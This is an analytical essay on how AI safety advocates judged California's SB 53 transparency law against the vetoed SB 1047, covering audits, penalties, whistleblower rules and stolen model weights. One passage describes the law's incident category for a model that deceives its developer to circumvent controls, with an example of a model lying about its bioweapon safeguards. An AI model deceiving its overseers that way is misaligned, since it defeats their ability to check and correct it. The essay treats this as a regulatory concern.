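# How AI safety advocates judged California's SB 53 against SB 1047

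## What SB 1047 required and what SB 53 kept, September 2024 to September 2025

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models, often called frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and exactly a year later signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or disasters of similar size. SB 53 requires them to publish how they handle such risks and report certain incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of danger.

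AI safety groups were among the sponsors of both bills. In California, a bill can have sponsors, outside organisations that formally promote it and help its author shape it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, but the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI safety legislation, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

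### SB 1047 and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it on 29 August, according to the final version sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Before training a model, the bill required the developer to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep test records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

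"Critical harm" was a narrow category. It covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. A last clause added other harms of comparable severity.

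To check that developers met these duties, the bill would have required each one to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved state regulations on audits and on which models the law covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

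Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted it for applying strict standards to large systems even outside high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He did not dispute the need to act before a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

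### The Working Group report

Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise him on a better approach. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

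The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should make them share what they know and ensure that outsiders can check it. As a warning, it cited tobacco and oil companies, which held internal evidence of harm while telling the public something else. It recommended public disclosure of safety practices and test results, protection for whistleblowers, third-party assessment, and a system like those in medicine for reporting harmful events. It also wanted the thresholds for who a law covers to be easy to revise.

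Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the report that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and loss of control had grown, even since their March draft. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

It is not entirely clear how far the report supports mandatory audits. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" and said that transparency often falls short without some means of verification. But much of its detail on the point concerned independent researchers: their access to models, legal protection for those who test them, and channels for reporting the flaws they find. This differs considerably from the yearly compliance audit in SB 1047. Commenters on the draft had also warned that the field of AI evaluation was immature. A legislator who wanted audits could fairly cite the report in support of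 the principle, but would still have to design them.

### The two final texts

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as signed. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The "operations" in the first row are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
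|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus some expensive modified versions; operators of large computing clusters | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); the main duties fall only on large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million the year before |
| Safety plan | Protocol in place before training; redacted version public; developer must follow it | Published frontier AI framework; developer must follow it |
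| Duty to prevent unreasonable risk | Reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and the models it controls | None |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developer describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services (OES); 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
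| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Regulator | New Board of Frontier Models | No new body; OES receives reports and the Department of Technology advises on definitions |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training computing cost, 30% for repeat violations, where harm or imminent danger results; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only |

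SB 53 kept much of SB 1047, including a published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection, enforcement by the Attorney General and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It added a public transparency report with every new frontier model, in which large frontier developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

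SB 53 set a slightly higher threshold for disaster than SB 1047. It defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It narrowed the definition of a reportable incident much more. SB 1047 counted events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, while most of SB 53's categories require that someone has already been harmed.

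SB 53 does not resolve the first objection in Newsom's veto message. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold as SB 1047 of 10^26 operations, and then exempts companies with lower revenue from most of the duties. Small, specialised models remain outside the law, though the Legislature acknowledged in its findings that they may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Between 2024 and 2025, the state greatly changed how much it asked of the largest developers but hardly changed which developers it targeted.

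### What "liability" meant

News coverage tended to describe SB 1047 as a liability bill. The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reported that the Attorney General could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. That is a fair shorthand, but it omits that the developer also had to have violated the law, for instance by failing to take reasonable care, and that the harm or danger had to come from that violation.

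To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies building similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Having a written protocol would not have been enough to avoid liability, but a careful company would have had a defence if someone misused its model.

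If a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The limit rose to 30 percent for later violations. The bill covered a newly trained model only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalties for such models would have exceeded $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

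The percentage penalty required harm or danger, but some other remedies the Attorney General could seek did not. The enrolled text also allowed damages, punitive damages and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) for violations of the bill. A developer that skipped its audit without causing harm or danger would not have faced the percentage penalty, but it might still have faced an injunction.

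SB 53 allows penalties against a large frontier developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or violates its own frontier AI framework. A penalty doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, which in one respect makes SB 53 easier to enforce than SB 1047. But penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost to train, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

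SB 53 comes closest to regulating conduct where it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Each framework must address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but the law lets the developer set the standard of safety on each. The developer can also revise its framework, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A vague framework is mostly just harder to violate, whereas under SB 1047 a weak protocol could itself have counted against a developer in court.

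### What SB 53 never had, and what it lost in September

No version of SB 53 contained SB 1047's liability for harm or its shutdown requirement. Wiener left both out when he wrote the new bill, so legislators did not remove them.

A much weaker shutdown provision came up in July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and Wiener agreed on a package of amendments. One would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee stressed that this was only a disclosure requirement. A company could have answered "no" and still complied. The provision did not last, as the list of framework topics in the signed law does not mention shutdown.

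The same July package added audits, which SB 53 had lacked. The committee considered this a serious gap and compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Wiener accepted annual audits by independent third parties, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. These audits were already weaker than those in SB 1047. SB 53's auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether that protocol was clear enough to judge compliance, while SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care.

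The July package also introduced tiered penalties, which rose if the company had acted knowingly or if the violation created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe. This was the closest SB 53 came to SB 1047's approach, but the danger affected only the size of the penalty. The offence was still a failure to meet the transparency rules.

Then came the amendments of 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the purpose of the bill's narrowing was to address opposition concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported it. These were the main changes between the summer version and the law:

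| | Before the cuts | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |
| Power to adjust who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends; Legislature decides |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
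| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |

The September amendments also excused false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, required some kinds of incidents to be reported only if they caused actual harm, and barred cities and counties from passing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Audits were in SB 53 for about seven weeks at most, which affects how to read safety advocates' later complaints. Wiener had accepted audits, the larger penalty, contractor protection and the Attorney General's power over scope in his bill that summer, and the Legislature dropped them in its last days of work on it. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had blocked the shutdown requirement and liability for harm a year earlier, and restoring them would have meant reopening the argument that Wiener had lost.

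The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's tracking page *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and the California Governor's Office described its contents as "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

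## Why Encode, other sponsors and Wiener backed the narrower bill, July to October 2025

Encode praised SB 53, but it was a sponsor of both that bill and SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel and vice president of state affairs, had worked on SB 1047 for another of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that Wiener had published an outline of SB 1047 and then looked for organisations, including the fund, to help him turn it into full legislation.

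On 9 July 2025, the day Wiener announced SB 53's transparency rules, Encode AI (2025) endorsed the bill in a press release. It argued that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments, and that SB 53 would write these into law for all the largest developers. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder and president, called the bill "a common-sense consensus on AI development". Calvin said it showed that Californians "do not need to choose between AI innovation and safety." The release did not mention SB 1047 or the duties Wiener had dropped from it.

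Encode also had good reason to want a state to regulate AI, because it had just spent six weeks defending states' right to do so. It had organised five open letters, together representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents, against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The US Senate had removed the ban from a budget bill.

Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, defended the final version at an Assembly hearing on 11 September, six days after amendments removed audits and cut the maximum penalty. He said the amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, and brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Encode had also told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the amendments (*Require AI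 to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

Billen was only partly right about the Working Group. The amendments gave smaller frontier developers some reporting duties. But the committee's analysis for that hearing, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the audits had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The Working Group had also cautioned against using general measures of company size to decide who a law covers, and the amendments raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The changes probably improved the bill's chances with Newsom more than they aligned it with the report.

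Economic Security California Action had a different priority: CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. Its director, Teri Olle, spent nearly all her testimony in July and September on it. She said that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million, and that New York's equivalent project already supported more than 200 researchers. In September she pointed out that the CalCompute part of the bill had not changed since the committee last voted on it.

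When Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) again focused mostly on CalCompute, which Olle said would "democratize access to critical AI infrastructure". This was optimistic, since the law only sets up a group to plan the cluster, and only once the Legislature provides money for it.

### Evidence first, rules later

The third sponsor, the Secure AI Project, emphasised the information SB 53 would provide. Its co-founder, Thomas Woodside, said in Encode's July release that the bill would give "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". Other supporters said this visibility might be worth having even if the law required little else, because disclosure would produce evidence that would lead to better rules.

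Their argument began with how little anyone knows about AI. At a hearing on 16 July, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-founded the company behind Google Docs, testified that he had never seen a technology "less well understood by the people who are building it", and that nobody could predict when catastrophic risks would arise (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). A legislature that writes detailed safety requirements with so little knowledge may require the wrong things. But the committee's September analysis also cited the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, in which early measures may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to act.

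In the meantime, the state can require disclosure. The largest developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, incident reports add information about what goes wrong afterward, and protected employees can reveal dangers the company left out. In Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September press release that collected endorsements, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley said disclosure would "produce public information that helps surface signs of threats". Andreas Stuhlmüller, the chief executive of the AI company Elicit, said in the same release that it would help supply "the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions about AI." Brookings, a Washington research institute, described disclosure as "information infrastructure" for future AI policy.

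The law also requires state officials to report this evidence to legislators. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) must send them an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must send one on whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers.

I think this is the best argument for SB 53 as a policy rather than a compromise. It also addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 was not based on enough evidence.

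The weak point of this approach is that much of the evidence may not reach the public. The yearly OES report combines incidents and does not name the companies involved, though OES may share individual reports with legislators. The summaries of risks from internal use stay confidential. The Legislature also has no obligation to act on what it learns.

The Center for AI Safety, whose action fund had sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53, was less enthusiastic. Its newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which had required specific controls, such as the ability to shut a model down. It still described each of SB 53's new duties as useful, because governments need disclosure to track the risks of frontier models, incident reports to step in before harm becomes catastrophic, and whistleblowers to tell them whether companies are complying.

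The argument for incident reports fits the final text poorly, because most kinds of critical safety incident count only once harm has occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Wiener's September release called the requirement to report such deception a world first. It gave the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its safeguards against helping to build a bioweapon are working.

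### Promises with a penalty attached

Supporters also claimed SB 53 would bring a more immediate legal benefit. Billen told the September hearing that many companies had publicly committed to basic safety testing and transparency, and that the bill would be the first law to hold them to those commitments. A company that ignored its own safety policy had previously risked mostly bad publicity, but the state can now seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that does so.

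Publication lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. Wiener's September release contrasted public disclosure with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency. SB 53's disclosures are less detailed but public.

In July, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said companies would define their own safety protocols, publish them and then have to follow them. She considered this a significant difference from SB 1047 and a reply to companies that say they know their products best. The arrangement also limits the legal gain to what companies promise in their protocols.

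Even so, a legal duty to keep and publish a framework makes it harder for companies to abandon the practice. Anthropic argued in its support letter, which the committee's analysis reproduced, that without SB 53 competition might push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said it already followed the practices the bill required.

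The narrower bill split the industry, though perhaps not evenly. The main business and technology associations still opposed it, at least without further amendments. Accounts of OpenAI's position differ. CalMatters listed the company as an opponent that preferred a national policy, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico report that neither OpenAI nor Meta had publicly opposed the bill. Anthropic was the only large AI developer to speak at the September hearing.

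### What Wiener learned from SB 1047

At the July hearing, Wiener defended SB 1047 as "well constructed" and said that requiring safety tests had seemed reasonable because the large labs had already promised to do them. When Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked what he had learned, he said that the public broadly supported safety measures and that polls had shown almost 80 percent support for SB 1047. He said he had also learned that some people in the industry wanted sensible regulation, while others would oppose "the most minimal thing".

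Wiener returned to the subject in October on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that both sides had projected their hopes and fears onto SB 1047 and had described a much bigger bill than the one he wrote. He called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said he had lost supporters over it. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, doubted that polls on AI meant much and compared them to asking people whether quasars will end the world.

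These are mostly lessons about politics, not evidence that disclosure protects people better than a duty to take reasonable care, and Wiener did not argue that it does. He said on the podcast that SB 1047 was a liability law, that this "didn't fly", and that SB 53 is therefore a transparency law.

The way Wiener built the new bill fits that explanation. He began with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and waited for the Working Group's report before adding more. The California Chamber of Commerce took no position on that early version. After the report came out, his office changed the bill to "more closely align" with it, Tech Policy Press reported. He often pointed out that the group included opponents of SB 1047, which made it harder to dismiss its recommendations as the work of his allies. He told the July hearing that, given the veto,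 he had to make sure the administration would be on board.

### A "very light touch"

At the September hearing, Dixon asked how legislators could know that SB 53 would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that the bill was "very light touch", though he also thought it would be "impactful". He argued that modest rules now would serve innovation, because a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction against the industry than the bill. He was answering a sceptical legislator before the committee voted, and it passed the bill 12 to 1. His later congressional campaign page, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, instead credits him with "sweeping AI guardrails".

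On the podcast, Wiener understated one of the law's requirements. He agreed with the hosts that a company could choose to have no safety policy as long as it said so, and he expected public embarrassment to prevent this. But the law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, even if that framework could say very little.

He made the opposite mistake about smaller frontier developers, saying they would have to disclose a summary of their safety policy. The report the law requires from them covers matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and need not assess catastrophic risk.

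Wiener gave more weight to whistleblower protection than SB 53's "light touch" label might suggest. He said existing law protected employees who reported illegal conduct, while SB 53 would also protect those who reported conduct that was dangerous but legal. This added protection matters more under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 leaves more dangerous conduct legal.

### Why a state, and what next

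Wiener said repeatedly that he would prefer a single federal law, but he did not expect one soon because Congress had not passed even a basic data privacy law. In September he told the committee that passing SB 53 would send a "very, very loud signal" to the rest of the country because of California's size and role in technology. He added that the law would not disadvantage Californian companies, because it applies to any developer that does business in the state.

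Alan Rozenshtein, Frazier's co-host and a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepted that California had the legal power to act. But he argued to Wiener that the way companies build frontier models affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, which makes it a natural subject for Congress. Wiener largely agreed. He said that 50 different sets of state rules would be undesirable and that states should coordinate. But he worried that Congress might pass a weak law and use it to block stronger state ones, and he did not think California should wait for something better.

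Senator Scott Wiener was vaguer about whether SB 53 was enough. In his July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the bill "strikes the right balance" and was still "a work in progress", meaning that he would refine it over the coming weeks. Other supporters more readily called it a step. In Encode's July release, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, described greater transparency as "an important step", and Billen called the final bill "an essential step forward".

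Wiener did not present SB 53 as the first stage of a plan to restore SB 1047's stronger duties in either hearing or on the podcast. When Frazier asked in October what he would do next, Wiener said he had no specific AI plans for 2026, though he expected good work from colleagues. By February 2026 he was recommending the law as a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

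## What safety advocates said the law lacked, September 2025 to February 2026

Many of the advocates who criticised SB 53 had supported it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September 2025 listed as supporters the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies threats to human survival; the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers; and Oakland Privacy, a grassroots transparency group. People from all three later criticised the final text. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments of 5 September, so the list is better evidence of support for the bill before those amendments than for the law.

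### Trust without verification

The Working Group had called its approach "trust but verify". After the independent audits were cut from the bill, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described what remained as more "trust" than "verify". Catching a company that broke its own safety commitments would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Munoz (2025), in *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, reported a similar complaint from Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems policy at Syracuse University. Ekbia thought the law put the burden on whistleblowers, but was perhaps the best anyone could hope for given the hostility to regulation.

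Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, developed the objection in a November 2025 paper. ARI expected the state to learn of violations from press reports, tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and therefore to act only in "fairly egregious cases". It noted that legislators from both parties in states such as Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills requiring third-party audits.

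Redactions make checking even harder. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives officials no express right to read that version. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, pointed out that SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety plans.

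These critics described the law's text correctly. Losing the audits mattered less in the short term than it sounds, because they would not have begun until 2030. Anyone who expects dangerous systems before 2030 also had reason to object to the summer version of the bill.

Transformer also partly answered this criticism, noting that published safety policies create a public record, which judges and juries could later use to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. SB 53 might therefore help restore some of the liability that Wiener gave up. But people usually sue after someone has been harmed, while an audit could reveal beforehand that a company had broken its safety policy.

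The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the Attorney General another way to hold companies to account. But one commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a supporter's summary of the law, worried that the ban would lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. Another replied that companies must still publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. That answers the worry for official documents, but executives can still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts.

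### A framework that promises very little

ARI's second objection was that SB 53 does not require a company's promises to be adequate. Audits would not have met this objection, since they check whether a company has kept its promises. ARI argued that a company could tell the public, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". Even if a company found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law would not require the company to reduce it.

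The first claim is slightly overstated. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a document that does not comply. A company with no protocols would struggle to meet that definition. One participant in the discussion of the supporter's summary thought the law probably required companies to say something sufficiently detailed, but wanted to see how the state implemented it.

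A company with weak protocols would have much less to fear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which was about to approve the bill, wrote that it set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This is close to ARI's reading.

ARI also objected that a company could drop a safety commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI did not mention that the company must publish a justification for a material change, but the law gives nobody the power to reject a poor one. Having to publish a justification could embarrass a company that weakens its framework just before releasing a risky model, but it would not stop the release.

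*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a commentary on Stanford Law School's website, made a broader case against relying on disclosure. It argued that companies have to describe what they do but don't have to prove that it works. Financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. The commentary scored SB 53 against four principles of AI governance and gave it an average of 1.75 out of 5.

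The score is less persuasive than the argument because it includes a mark of 1 for data stewardship, although SB 53 was never meant to regulate training data. The commentary also overstated how exact SB 1047 was, describing a ban on releasing models that failed "defined safety tests". SB 1047's ban was based on unreasonable risk and left developers to design most of the tests, though it did set a standard that a company could fail.

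Supporters mostly did not deny that the law lacked the standard. The summary of the law called it "a pretty great step" and expressed hope that later legislation would build on it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that the approach was "evidence-generating policy".

### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Woodside told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model would probably still have some safeguards at first, but a thief with full control could "train those away".

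The July version of SB 53 required developers to report theft of model weights that could lead to safety risks. The September amendments limited this requirement to theft that results in death or bodily injury. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the same outlet that theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure. The injuries would come later, for instance when somebody used the model to build a biological weapon.

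This is the most damaging of the specific objections, because a prompt report of a theft could plausibly prevent harm. The state could warn other agencies or help the company trace the thief, but only if it knew about the theft. The law's faster 24-hour deadline does not help, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone generally does not count as one.

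Two other provisions reduce the problem slightly. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights and how it responds to critical safety incidents. If the company promises in the framework to report any theft to the authorities, it must keep that promise, but the company again decides whether to make it. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office to explain the September amendments, a spokesperson replied that the office was unable to answer.

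### Is it really $20,000 a life?

The outlet also divided SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. It compared this with the nearly $5.7 trillion combined market value of the five Bay Area companies it said the law covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

The figure misdescribes the law. SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules or its own framework, not for causing deaths. A company could owe $1 million for lying about its safety measures even if nobody was hurt. If it followed the rules and its framework, it would owe nothing under SB 53, even if its model killed thousands of people.

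The limit also applies to each violation, so a company that broke its framework and then hid the resulting disaster could face more than one penalty. The figure of 50 includes serious injuries as well as deaths. The September amendments lowered it from 100, according to the San Francisco Public Press. This was one of the few late changes that broadened the bill.

Victims cannot sue a developer under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce. The law does not stop them from suing under ordinary California law, because it leaves other legal duties in place. Stanford Law School's commentary described the Attorney General's office as a likely bottleneck, since it must also handle consumer protection, antitrust and civil rights cases.

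The critics' arithmetic was wrong, but a $1 million penalty is still small for any company the clause covers. The Assembly committee called enforcement "much more lenient" than under SB 1047. Edwards (2025) wrote in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* that the law lacked the "stronger enforcement teeth" of the vetoed bill. Tsalidis was less dismissive of small fines. She thought technology companies were "very transactional" and would have no reason to comply if there were no financial penalty.

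By contrast, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The law partly addresses this concern by tying penalties to the severity of the violation.

### Who can blow the whistle

If the state relies on insiders to detect violations, it matters which insiders the law protects. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press published a second investigation, this one on SB 53's whistleblower rules. It mainly criticized the September change that limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The committee had noted that dropping contractors would exclude outside auditors and red-teamers (people who test a model by attacking it).

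Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network called the narrowing "concerning" and said the broadest possible definition was always the most protective. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the limits. He told the outlet that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. His argument is weaker because SB 53 does not protect leaks to the press. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, and reports that reach the state are exempt from California's public records law.

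The investigation wrongly reported that SB 53 protects employees who raise a concern before harm occurs only if they can accurately predict a catastrophe. Rosenberg said an employee would need "a crystal ball". But the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, not proof that the disaster will happen. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, helps determine which jobs qualify for protection, not what employees in those jobs may report.

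Wiener was therefore right, though rather unsure, when he told the outlet in November that protection would apply "before or after" harm. He had less support for calling it a bold new step to protect people who report dangers that break no law. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal rules for aviation, cars and railways, and California's health care law, already protected such reports, and covered a wider range of workers and smaller dangers than SB 53 did.

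Employees outside the safety teams have some protection. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, and AGORA's copy of SB 53 shows that the act expressly preserves that right for reports about SB 53. Since a company violates the act by breaking its published framework, an engineer on a product team who reports such a breach to the state should be protected. But the section does not protect an engineer who reports a serious danger that the framework never addressed. The lack of a minimum standard for frameworks therefore also weakens the whistleblower rules, because most employees can safely report less when a framework promises less.

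### New York's stricter bill moves closer

Critics of SB 53 could point to New York's RAISE Act as a stronger bill. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it when Newsom signed SB 53. ARI praised the bill for requiring reasonable safety protocols and barring the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. Tsalidis said it closed the loophole on stolen weights, because developers would have to report incidents showing an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

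Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amending bills, introduced in January 2026, were still in committee in February. The table lists the agreed terms.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed, December 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Main test for who is covered | More than $100 million spent on computing | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
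| Theft of weights that has not hurt anyone | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Detail in the safety framework | Detailed safety protocol | Must describe measures "in detail" | Must describe the developer's "approach" |

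New York kept some advantages over California. Its deadline is shorter, and its Department of Financial Services will have a dedicated office, paid for by the companies, to oversee developers. California has no such office. But the agreement removed the two features that ARI and Tsalidis had singled out for praise.

The final agreement on New York's bill cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. That is hard to describe as preserving liability, though the San Francisco Public Press reported that the sponsors had preserved the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions. The sponsors did resist a larger concession. The outlet cited a report that Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, after lobbying by OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology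 investors.

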